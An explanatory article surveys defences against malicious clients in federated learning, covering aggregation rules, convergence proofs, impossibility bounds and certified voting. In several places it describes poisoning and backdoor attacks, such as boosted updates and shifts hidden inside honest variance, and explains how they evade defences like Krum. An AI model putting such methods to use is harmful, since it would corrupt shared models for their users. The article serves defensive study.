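# Evaluating defences against malicious clients in federated learning: experiments and proofs

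## How malicious clients can corrupt a shared model, and what a defence promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and proposed it for mobile-phone data, which are often private and sometimes too bulky to upload. Google uses it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, also mention credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank and a drug-discovery project among more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

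Each client keeps its own data, so the server cannot inspect the data and has no easy way to check that a client computed its result honestly. An attacker who controls some of the clients, whether fakes they enrolled or real devices they broke into, can exploit this to corrupt the model for everyone. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which work at the server. Some are supported by simulated attacks, others by mathematical proofs, and a few by both.

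### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes an update, meaning the change to the model's parameters that it will send back.
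4. The server collects the updates and combines them into one.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The method of combining updates in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard rule is a weighted mean. Let $w_t$ stand for the model's parameters at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total number of examples across the clients in the round. Then

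$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

so a client with 200 examples counts for twice as much as a client with 100.

McMahan and colleagues described two ways for a client to produce its update. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient on its data (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), and the server moves the model a short step against the weighted mean of these gradients. In FedAvg, each client takes several gradient steps on its own data before sending its update. A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps. For example, a client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps per update. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg with one pass and the whole local dataset as a single batch.

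The extra local work reduces communication, which is the main bottleneck when clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes FedAvg as the most widely used aggregation algorithm. The extra local work also changes what clients send to the server. In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient computed at the same shared model, whereas a FedAvg client sends the result of a series of local steps that each depend on its own data, so two honest clients with different data can end up further apart.

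Federated learning also has two forms that differ in scale. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there can be up to ten billion, of which the server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 for each round. A given device will probably take part only once in a training task, and 5% or more of those selected will drop out. In cross-silo training, the clients are between 2 and 100 organisations that are nearly always available, and most take part in every round. An attacker who controls one client may have little influence on a model trained by millions of phones but a great deal on one trained by ten hospitals.

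### What the attacker can do

A single malicious client can make the weighted mean of the clients' updates equal any vector it chooses, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose that five clients count equally and that the four honest updates sum to $S$. To make the mean equal $U$, the malicious client sends $5U - S$. The same method works for any fixed weights, as long as the malicious client's weight is not zero. The theory calls such a client Byzantine and assumes that it may send anything, knows the other clients' updates and the server's aggregation rule, and may collude with other malicious clients.

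An attacker who knows less can be nearly as effective by scaling up its update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which the malicious client trains a corrupted model $w^*$ and sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$. The boost factor $\beta$ cancels the dilution from averaging. With 30 equally weighted clients and a server that applies the mean at full strength, $\beta$ is 30. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new shared model is close to $w^*$.

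Plain averaging is still the norm in practice. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from industry and universities and found no security guarantee against poisoning for 11 of them.

Some attackers try to lower the shared model's accuracy on all inputs, which is called untargeted poisoning. Others use a backdoor attack, which makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs while it behaves normally elsewhere. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker may make a small visual mark trigger the wrong label, or may make the model mislabel every green car. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The server can notice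 untargeted poisoning from the fall in accuracy, but a backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, and the server does not know which inputs to check. Some attacks have features of both types, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data on its clients, for instance by swapping labels, and the clients then train as usual. In update poisoning, the attacker sets the update directly and can ignore the training procedure. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning because it also results in an altered update, so a defence that withstood every possible update would withstand poisoned data too. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning may still matter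 more in some deployments, because far more people can feed bad data to a phone than can rewrite the software that computes its update.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about how many clients the attacker controls, what it knows, and what it can do. Any claim about a defence is relative to the threat model used in the analysis.

### The basic defences

*Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, surveys 50 papers on defences and sorts the methods partly by what they do to the updates. Some discard suspicious updates or parts of them, some give them less weight, and some alter them. The six methods below recur throughout the literature, both as defences and as baselines for newer ones.

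Under **Krum**, the server keeps one update and discards the rest. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest others, where $n$ is now the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones to withstand, and it picks the update with the lowest total. If the total included distances to all the updates, one malicious client could send a huge vector to shift the centre of the group, and a second could place its update at the shifted centre and be selected. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count only the nearest neighbours.

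**Coordinate-wise median.** For each model parameter, the server takes the median of the values the clients sent. The result may not match any one client's update.

**Trimmed mean.** The server again works parameter by parameter. It sorts the values, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both the median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean requires dropping at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients.

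**Norm clipping.** The server sets a maximum length $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta$ with $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert/M)$, which shrinks any longer update to length $M$ without changing its direction. This weakens the boosted attack described above. Clipping doesn't exclude any client, so a malicious client keeps some influence.

**Comparison with a trusted dataset (FLTrust).** The server collects a small clean dataset, of perhaps 100 examples, and uses it to compute its own update $g_0$ each round. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, and sets negative scores to zero. It then rescales all the updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights. An update more than 90° from $g_0$ therefore gets no weight, and an attacker can't gain influence by sending a larger update.

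**Detection from a client's history.** *FLDetector* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one, plus a correction for how far the shared model has moved since, and measures the distance between the prediction and the update it receives. As *FedRecover* (2022) describes it, the server flags a client whose updates disagree with the predictions in multiple rounds. It then removes the flagged clients and, according to Khan and colleagues, restarts the training. This assumes that the same clients take part repeatedly, which is realistic for hospitals but mostly not for phones.

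To see how the rules behave in a small example, suppose that the model has one parameter and five clients with equal weight. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the malicious one sends −10. The mean is −1.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end discards −10 and 1.1 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives about 0.97. The table adds three of the other methods, and its last column gives the range of results if the malicious client can send any number. FLDetector is not included because it needs several rounds.

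| Aggregation rule | Result when the fifth client sends −10 | Possible results, whatever it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | any number |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | about 0.97 | about 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Krum with $f = 1$, ties to the first client | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1.5, then the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| FLTrust, with a server update of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 for any non-zero update |

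The example is an easy case for the defences because the honest clients nearly agree and the model has only one parameter. One of the neural networks that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had 1,663,370. If the honest updates were 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, their mean would still be 1.0, but the malicious client could place the median anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The number of attackers also matters. If a second client in the original example sends −10 instead of its honest 1.0, the trimmed mean still drops only one value from each end, and the result is −2.7.

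### Two kinds of claim

The middle column of the table shows the results of an experiment that tested each rule against one attack. The last column is a small theorem that covers every number the fifth client could send, assuming the other four are honest and send the updates listed.

The same difference appears in research on real models. Empirical robustness is performance measured under particular attacks, so a successful experiment supports only the claim that those attacks failed in the setting tested. A formal guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed, provided the stated premises hold.

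Norm clipping illustrates the limits of a purely experimental claim. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and had an attacker try to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. With one malicious client in every round, a clipping threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it on its own, but adding a little random noise to the updates helped. The attacker knew the threshold and kept within it, which makes the result more convincing. However, the paper offers no proof, and Sun and colleagues point out that a better attack within the same threshold may exist. In an earlier experiment, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The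 attacks and settings differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither establishes what clipping would do in a third setting.

Krum, by contrast, comes with a proof. Blanchard and colleagues showed that, on average, the update it selects points in roughly the direction of the true gradient, provided that $n$ exceeds $2f + 2$, that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and that their gradients scatter little compared with the true gradient's length. Cao and colleagues then tested Krum against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. On MNIST, a set of images of the ten handwritten digits, the attack raised the model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90, no better than guessing. This result is consistent with the proof, which covers only training that meets its conditions. Avent and colleagues had already warned that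 real learning problems often fail to meet such conditions, and had called for more testing of defences that come with proofs.

FLTrust is supported by both experiments and a proof. In tests on six datasets, it withstood existing attacks and an adaptive one. On MNIST, with 60% of the clients malicious, its error rate was 0.04, the same as FedAvg's with no attack. Cao and colleagues also proved that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack, and the digit classifier in the tests was a neural network. The theorem therefore does not explain the good test result, and anyone using FLTrust on a neural network can rely only on the tests.

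MultiKrum extends Krum by averaging several of the best-scoring updates instead of keeping only one, and practitioners have often preferred it because it performed better in tests. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is a robust aggregation rule, almost nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. They also showed that their bounds on its error are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic conditions.

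## What a proof of convergence guarantees

The most common formal guarantee for a defence is a convergence theorem, which states that training will end near a good model for the honest clients even if $f$ of the $n$ clients send arbitrary updates in every round. Each such theorem makes an assumption about how much the honest clients' updates differ from one another. An attacker can disguise harmful updates as normal variation, so the size of these differences limits how much protection any proof can give.

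### Krum's theorem

Blanchard and colleagues consider FedSGD with honest clients that compute their gradients on random samples from one shared distribution. These gradients equal the true gradient $g$ on average, but each one has some sampling error. If the model has $d$ parameters and the error in each has a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, the typical length of a client's error is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. The theorem applies if $n > 2f + 2$ and

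$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

Under these conditions, the update Krum selects is on average within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of the true gradient, and therefore points less than 90° away from it.

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 36. An honest client's typical error must then be less than 1/36 of the length of the true gradient. Averaging over more examples reduces this error, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the typical error on a single example equals the length of the true gradient, each client needs a batch of about 1,300 examples.

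The proof is hardest when Krum selects a malicious update. For this to happen, the update's total distance to its neighbours must be no greater than any honest update's total distance to its own neighbours. Each honest update has $f + 1$ non-neighbours, and at most $f$ of them are malicious, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour, even a malicious one, is no farther away than that honest non-neighbour. This lets Blanchard and colleagues bound the error of the selected update by distances between honest updates alone, whatever the attacker sends.

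A second theorem covers the whole of training. It allows loss functions with many minima, such as those of neural networks, provided that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the loss rises in a regular way far from the origin. It also needs the premise about sampling error to hold throughout, but the premise usually fails near a minimum, where the true gradient approaches zero and the sampling error doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret the result as guaranteeing that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient is no longer than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Inside that region, malicious clients can exploit the noise to steer the model. The region may also surround a poor solution, since a loss function can be flat where the loss is still high.

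*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) points out that the median and its variants rely on the same premise as Krum, that the variance of honest gradients is small relative to their average length.

### An attack inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits large differences between honest updates. The attacker uses the clients it controls to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. All of its clients then send the same vector, which differs from the mean by, for example, one standard deviation in every parameter. Each value looks ordinary, but if there are $d$ parameters, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the whole vector is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ away from the mean, about as far as a typical honest update.

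If errors in different parameters are independent, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, and so is the squared distance between the malicious vector and an honest update. But the malicious clients' vectors are at distance zero from one another, so they have the lowest totals, and Krum may therefore choose the malicious vector.

Whether the choice does harm depends on whether Krum's premise holds. If it holds with 100 clients and 20 attackers, the shift is less than 3% of the length of the true gradient, and the model still moves in nearly the right direction. If honest errors are longer than the gradient, the shift is too, and it can move the model in the wrong direction.

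Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the training data split among 51 clients. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. When about 20% of the clients were malicious and used a shift of one standard deviation, the model lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift, but a much cruder attack defeats it.

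They also measured how sensitive the two datasets were to such shifts by moving every client's parameters by 1.5 standard deviations with no defence in place. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 77.8% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the smaller drop on MNIST to clients agreeing more readily on the easier task, which limits how far the attacker can shift the parameters. One would expect this from Krum's theorem.

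The attack does not refute the theorem. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) objected that its key message, that defences fail when their assumptions do not hold, was close to a tautology, but took its main point to be that those assumptions might not always hold. This matters to anyone who relies on the proof, because the attacker needed neither knowledge of the honest clients' data nor unusual values. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* describes the general pattern as a small, consistent bias that is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates over many. Some later defences therefore use the clients' past gradients as well as the current ones.

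### Measuring how much honest clients differ

Krum's theorem assumes that honest clients' gradients differ only through sampling error, which larger batches reduce. With heterogeneous data, the gradients differ even when every client uses all its examples. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows what a defence can achieve in that case.

Their definition of success concerns the honest clients alone. Let $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on client $i$'s data, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)$ be the mean of these losses over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest clients. An algorithm is **$(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient** if, despite $f$ malicious clients, it outputs a model $\hat\theta$ with

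$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The algorithm does not know which clients are honest. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is a stronger guarantee.

The premise about the data is **$(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity**. It holds if, for every possible $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

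The left side is the variance of the honest clients' gradients. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ limits the variance there. $B^2$ limits how fast the variance can increase as the average gradient grows.

Earlier theory set $B$ to zero and so required one fixed limit on disagreement for all possible models. Allouah and colleagues show that even a tiny regression problem violates this requirement. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. One client holds the single example $x=1$ with target 0, and another holds $x=0$ with target 1. With half the squared error as the loss, their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. But the average gradient is $\theta/2$, whose square is also $\theta^2/4$, so the new condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

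### The breakdown point

The main theorem of Allouah and colleagues is an impossibility result. It concerns honest losses whose average is smooth and strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least some $\mu > 0$. If all that is known about the clients' data is that they satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity with $G > 0$, resilience requires that

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

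Even below that share of malicious clients, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

No algorithm can bound the error once the share of malicious clients reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, which is called the breakdown point. Before this result, the known limit was one half. The table shows how the new limit falls as $B^2$ rises. Its last column gives the factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

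| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most malicious clients tolerable out of 100 | Error factor with 20 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 19 | no guarantee possible |

At $B^2=1$, for example, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $0.0625\,G^2/\mu$, however long it trains. The factor rises steeply near the breakdown point. At $B^2=3$, it is 3.8 with 19 malicious clients, and no guarantee is possible with 20.

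The proof relies on the server's inability to tell which clients are honest. Take a model with one parameter and 100 clients in three groups, each with a bowl-shaped loss:

| Clients | Shape of the loss | Lowest point | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | steep | 10 | honest | malicious |
| 60 | shallow | 0 | honest | honest |
| 20 | steep | 0 | malicious | honest |

The malicious clients in each scenario follow the protocol, like honest clients with unusual data. The server therefore receives identical messages in both scenarios and must output the same model. If the steep bowls have curvature 1 and the shallow ones 0.01, the best model for the honest clients is about 9.7 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, so any single model is far from the best in at least one scenario.

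The 60 clients with shallow losses are honest in both scenarios, but their gradients are too small to determine the best model. If their losses were as steep as the others, the best model in scenario 1 would be 2.5, and the server's unavoidable error would be much smaller. $B$ limits how much the steepness can vary between clients. As the shallow losses become flat, the $B^2$ needed to describe scenario 2 rises towards 3, the value at which 20 malicious clients in 100 reach the breakdown point. $G$ limits how far apart the lowest points can be, but once $B^2$ reaches 3, the shallow losses can be arbitrarily flat, and both the distance between the lowest points and the error can grow without limit.

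The theorem describes the worst case among all problems with a given $G$ and $B$. A defence may do better on a particular dataset, but proving that it does would require knowing more about the data.

Allouah and colleagues show that, under standard conditions on convex losses, $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss. A curvature ratio $L_{\max}/\mu$ of only 2 gives $B^2 = 3$, so a value of 3 need not mean very unusual data. The smallest valid $B^2$ may be lower, but it is hard to compute because a valid $B^2$ must hold for every possible model.

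### What particular aggregation rules can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues also proved a positive result to show that the limits are tight. It relies on the aggregation rule being $(f,\kappa)$-robust, which means that, for any vectors and any group of $n-f$ clients, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean is at most $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The honest clients are one such group, so a small $\kappa$ keeps the output near their mean.

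The theorem covers training in which every client takes part in every round and each honest client sends the exact gradient on all its data. If $\kappa B^2 < 1$ and the average loss is smooth, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_0)-\min\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}})}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}$$

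where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. The second term vanishes with more training, while the first remains. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/3 for 20 malicious clients in 100. Putting this value into the first term gives the same factor as in the impossibility result.

Existing rules fall short of that ideal. For a slightly adapted version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that $\kappa = 6(1+f/(n-2f))$ is sufficient, which is 8 in the same example. The convergence theorem then applies only if $B^2$ is below 1/8, so it offers no guarantee for this rule even on the two-client regression problem, where $B^2=1$. Bareilles and colleagues have since introduced a tighter measure of robustness and improved the best known bounds for Krum. Nearest-neighbour mixing can also help. It averages each update with those closest to it before the server applies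 its usual rule. Combined with Krum or the trimmed mean, it brings $\kappa$ to within a constant factor of the best possible value. This gives the right order of error, but the constant still lowers the share of malicious clients that the proof can cover.

### Comparing the bounds with experiments

A bound can be correct and still be too large to be useful. Allouah and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple convex model, on MNIST. They used ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients. The error bound from earlier theory was so much larger than the new one that they call the earlier bound vacuous for practical purposes. They estimated the constants along a line from the best model to an arbitrary distant one whose parameters were all 10,000, so the size of the gap depends partly on that choice. But the older premise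 needs a limit that holds for all models, and it fails for distant ones.

In the same setting, they tested the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, all with nearest-neighbour mixing. The malicious clients reversed the signs of their gradients. Every rule failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A breakdown point that falls with heterogeneity can explain these failures, which the old limit of one half could not.

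A least-squares experiment showed the opposite mismatch, because training succeeded where earlier theory gave no guarantee. Seven honest clients each held one data point, and three malicious clients tried four attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. With the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing, training still converged, though more slowly. The new assumption holds for least squares in general, unlike the older one. It does not by itself prove that this run had to succeed, because with three malicious clients in ten the best possible $\kappa$ is 0.75, and the convergence theorem then applies only if the seven data points give a $B^2$ below 4/3.

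Allouah and colleagues then compared their bound with the measured error, using 20 honest clients and up to 19 malicious ones. The bound predicted the results well when few clients were malicious. When more than a quarter were malicious, it exceeded the loss of the untrained model and so gave no information. They attribute this to the proof technique, since the measured errors followed a curve of similar shape. To calculate the bound, they estimated $\kappa$ as the largest value observed under the four attacks, so the plotted curve is partly an empirical result, and a fifth attack might have produced a higher one.

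### Why the guarantee says little about backdoors

These theorems bound a loss or a gradient averaged over the honest clients' data, not the model's answer on any particular input. A backdoor changes the answers on only a few inputs. Suppose one honest example in 10,000 contains the attacker's trigger and the wrong answer adds 5 to the loss on that example. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, well below most values of $\varepsilon$. If no honest example contains the trigger, the backdoor need not raise the average loss at all.

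A strongly convex loss gives some indirect protection. It has a single best model, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ forces the trained model close to it. Neural networks lack this protection because many different networks can fit the honest data equally well. For them, the theorem bounds only the length of the gradient, which can be as small for a network with a backdoor as for a clean one.

Baruch and colleagues showed that a backdoor may have little effect on a model's average performance. Their malicious clients trained their models to label any image with a bright square in the corner as the digit 0, while keeping their parameters close to the mean of the honest clients' parameters. On MNIST with Krum, accuracy on ordinary images was 95.2%, compared with 96.1% without an attack, and the model labelled every image containing the square as 0. On CIFAR-10 with Krum, the attack succeeded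 on 95.1% of images containing the backdoor pattern, but ordinary accuracy fell more, from 59.6% to 52.5%. Ruling out a backdoor on a given input requires a different kind of proof, which certifies individual predictions.

### Performance on unseen data

Convergence theorems usually concern the loss on training data, but users care about the loss on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between the two. Earlier work had found similar guarantees on training loss whether malicious clients send arbitrary updates or only train on poisoned data. In experiments, however, arbitrary updates did more damage on unseen data, and nobody knew whether they were really more powerful or the poisoning attacks tested were just weak.

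Boudou and colleagues analyse uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on any input can change if one honest training example changes. On average, the gap between training loss and loss on new data cannot exceed this amount. For convex losses, and a rule that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best in direction, they proved that poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$. When at least a third of the clients are malicious, arbitrary updates can worsen it by at least an amount proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With 49 malicious clients in 100, the first expression is 0.96 and the second is 4.9. Both leave out constants, so the comparison shows only that the harm from arbitrary updates grows without limit as the malicious share approaches one half, while the harm from poisoned data does not.

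The difference arises because clients that send arbitrary updates can react during training. The proof compares two training runs that differ in one honest example. Malicious clients watch the honest updates and change their own messages as soon as they detect that example, which makes the two models move apart. A client that can only poison its data must choose the data before training starts, and the loss function limits the gradients they can produce.

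At least for convex losses and one aggregation rule, this result formally supports Avent and colleagues' conjecture that update poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning. It does not settle the case of 20 malicious clients in 100, because when fewer than a third of clients are malicious, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound for arbitrary updates but no strong lower bound. They explored the gap numerically.

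### Proofs with weaker premises

Work from 2026 removes some of the unrealistic conditions that earlier proofs required, such as every client taking part in every round. If a server samples five clients at random from 100, of which 20 are malicious, malicious clients form a majority in about 5% of rounds, and in those rounds a median or trimmed mean offers no protection. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that training can still be robust when only some clients take part. The method clips the differences between successive gradients, which limits the damage that a round with a malicious majority can do.

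Another common assumption is that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for a simple quadratic loss. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, dropped it for training in which clients add random noise to protect their privacy. Their main theorem also requires a limit on the disagreement between honest clients at the starting model only. A finite limit always exists there, but a larger one weakens the bound. The improvement is smaller without privacy noise, because their theorem for that case again assumes a fixed limit on disagreement for every possible model, as in the theory that Allouah and colleagues criticised.

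Islamov and colleagues also show how an unrealistic assumption can undermine a proof. The published error rate for a method called DP-BREM is better than the known lower bound allows. They trace the contradiction to an assumption that the clients' running averages of past gradients are independent and identically distributed. Such assumptions are hard to check for a neural network, which is one reason most authors test their defences instead of relying on proofs.

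Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, instead changed what the clients share. The clients jointly train the part of the model that extracts features from the data, and each client fits its own final layer, so honest clients with different data no longer need to agree on a complete model. Toso and colleagues proved that this removes the lasting error from heterogeneity and that the remaining errors shrink with more training or more data per client. They assume that one set of features suits all the honest clients, that these features are bounded, and that each client fits its final layer exactly in every round. They also need $\kappa$ to be below a threshold, so the guarantee still fails if too many clients are malicious.

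## What a certificate for individual predictions guarantees

A certificate for an individual prediction guarantees that the system would give that input the same label even if up to $m$ clients were malicious, whatever they sent. A convergence theorem, by contrast, can hold even for a model with a backdoor. The proof of the simplest such certificate takes a few lines and needs no assumptions about the loss function or how similar the clients' data are, but the server has to train many models instead of one.

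### Voting among groups of clients

In 2022 Xiaoyu Cao, the first author of the FLTrust paper, and three colleagues proposed a voting method called FLCert. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, describe its version with separate groups, which works as follows:

1. The server applies a hash function (a fixed rule that scrambles its input) to each client's identifier, and uses the result to assign the client to exactly one group.
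2. The clients in each group train a model together by ordinary federated learning, without any contact with the other groups.
3. To classify an input, the server runs it through every group's model, and each model casts one vote for a label.
4. The label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label with the lowest number.

The certificate follows from counting votes. Each malicious client belongs to one group. Suppose the worst, that a single malicious client completely controls its group's model. Then $m$ malicious clients control at most $m$ votes, and every other model is exactly what it would have been without them. The most harmful thing an attacker can do with a vote is to move it from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading label has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the result is therefore safe whenever

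$$v_1 - v_2 \ge 2m$$

provided that a tie would go to the leading label. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap must be strictly larger than $2m$.

Suppose 1,000 clients are divided into 500 groups, which cast 320 votes for the first label, 150 for the second and 30 for other labels. The first label leads the second by 170 votes. If 85 malicious clients each move one vote from the first label to the second, both end up with 235. The prediction is therefore certified against up to 85 malicious clients if the first label wins ties, and up to 84 if it does not.

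The same count applies when an attack may already have happened. Suppose the server observes 320 votes against 150 and at most 84 clients are malicious. The label would have been the same if every client had been honest, because at most 84 votes would have been different. The label may still be wrong, since honestly trained models can share a mistake.

It is pessimistic to assume that one client completely controls its group's model, particularly if the attacker can only mislabel data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies similar ensembles trained on one central dataset. It shows that a certificate can be tighter if it accounts for how each model responds to changed labels, because some models may not switch to the runner-up class after a single change. A certificate can't be tightened this way for clients that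 can send any update, because their effect on the model has no such limit.

### What the vote says about backdoors

The proof covers every form of poisoning, including backdoor attacks. But many backdoor attackers also change the input when they use the model, for instance by adding a bright square to an image of a 7. The marked image is a different input with its own vote count, so a certificate for the original image does not apply to it. If the honest models would label the marked image a 7 by a wide margin, the attacker can't change that result either, but the server can't check this in advance without knowing the mark.

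The certificate can be computed from the vote on any incoming image. Suppose 50 malicious clients have planted a backdoor that changes the winning label. The attacker's label did not win before they moved their votes, so it then leads by at most 100 votes out of 500. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore rules out a backdoor planted by 50 or fewer clients. This is a stronger guarantee against backdoors than any convergence theorem can provide, and it holds for neural networks.

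### More votes, fewer clients behind each

**Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the voting models label correctly by a vote margin too large for $m$ malicious clients to overturn. FLCert reached 81% on MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious. A 2021 predecessor reached 88% with 20 of 1,000 malicious. It trained each model on a random subset of the clients, and the subsets could overlap, so one client could influence several models.

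With separate groups, each client trains only its own group's model, so the clients' total work need not grow with the number of groups. Prediction takes more computation because every input has to pass through every group's model. For the digit classifier, which has 1,663,370 parameters, 500 copies have about 832 million parameters in total. A phone that makes its own predictions would need to store all of them.

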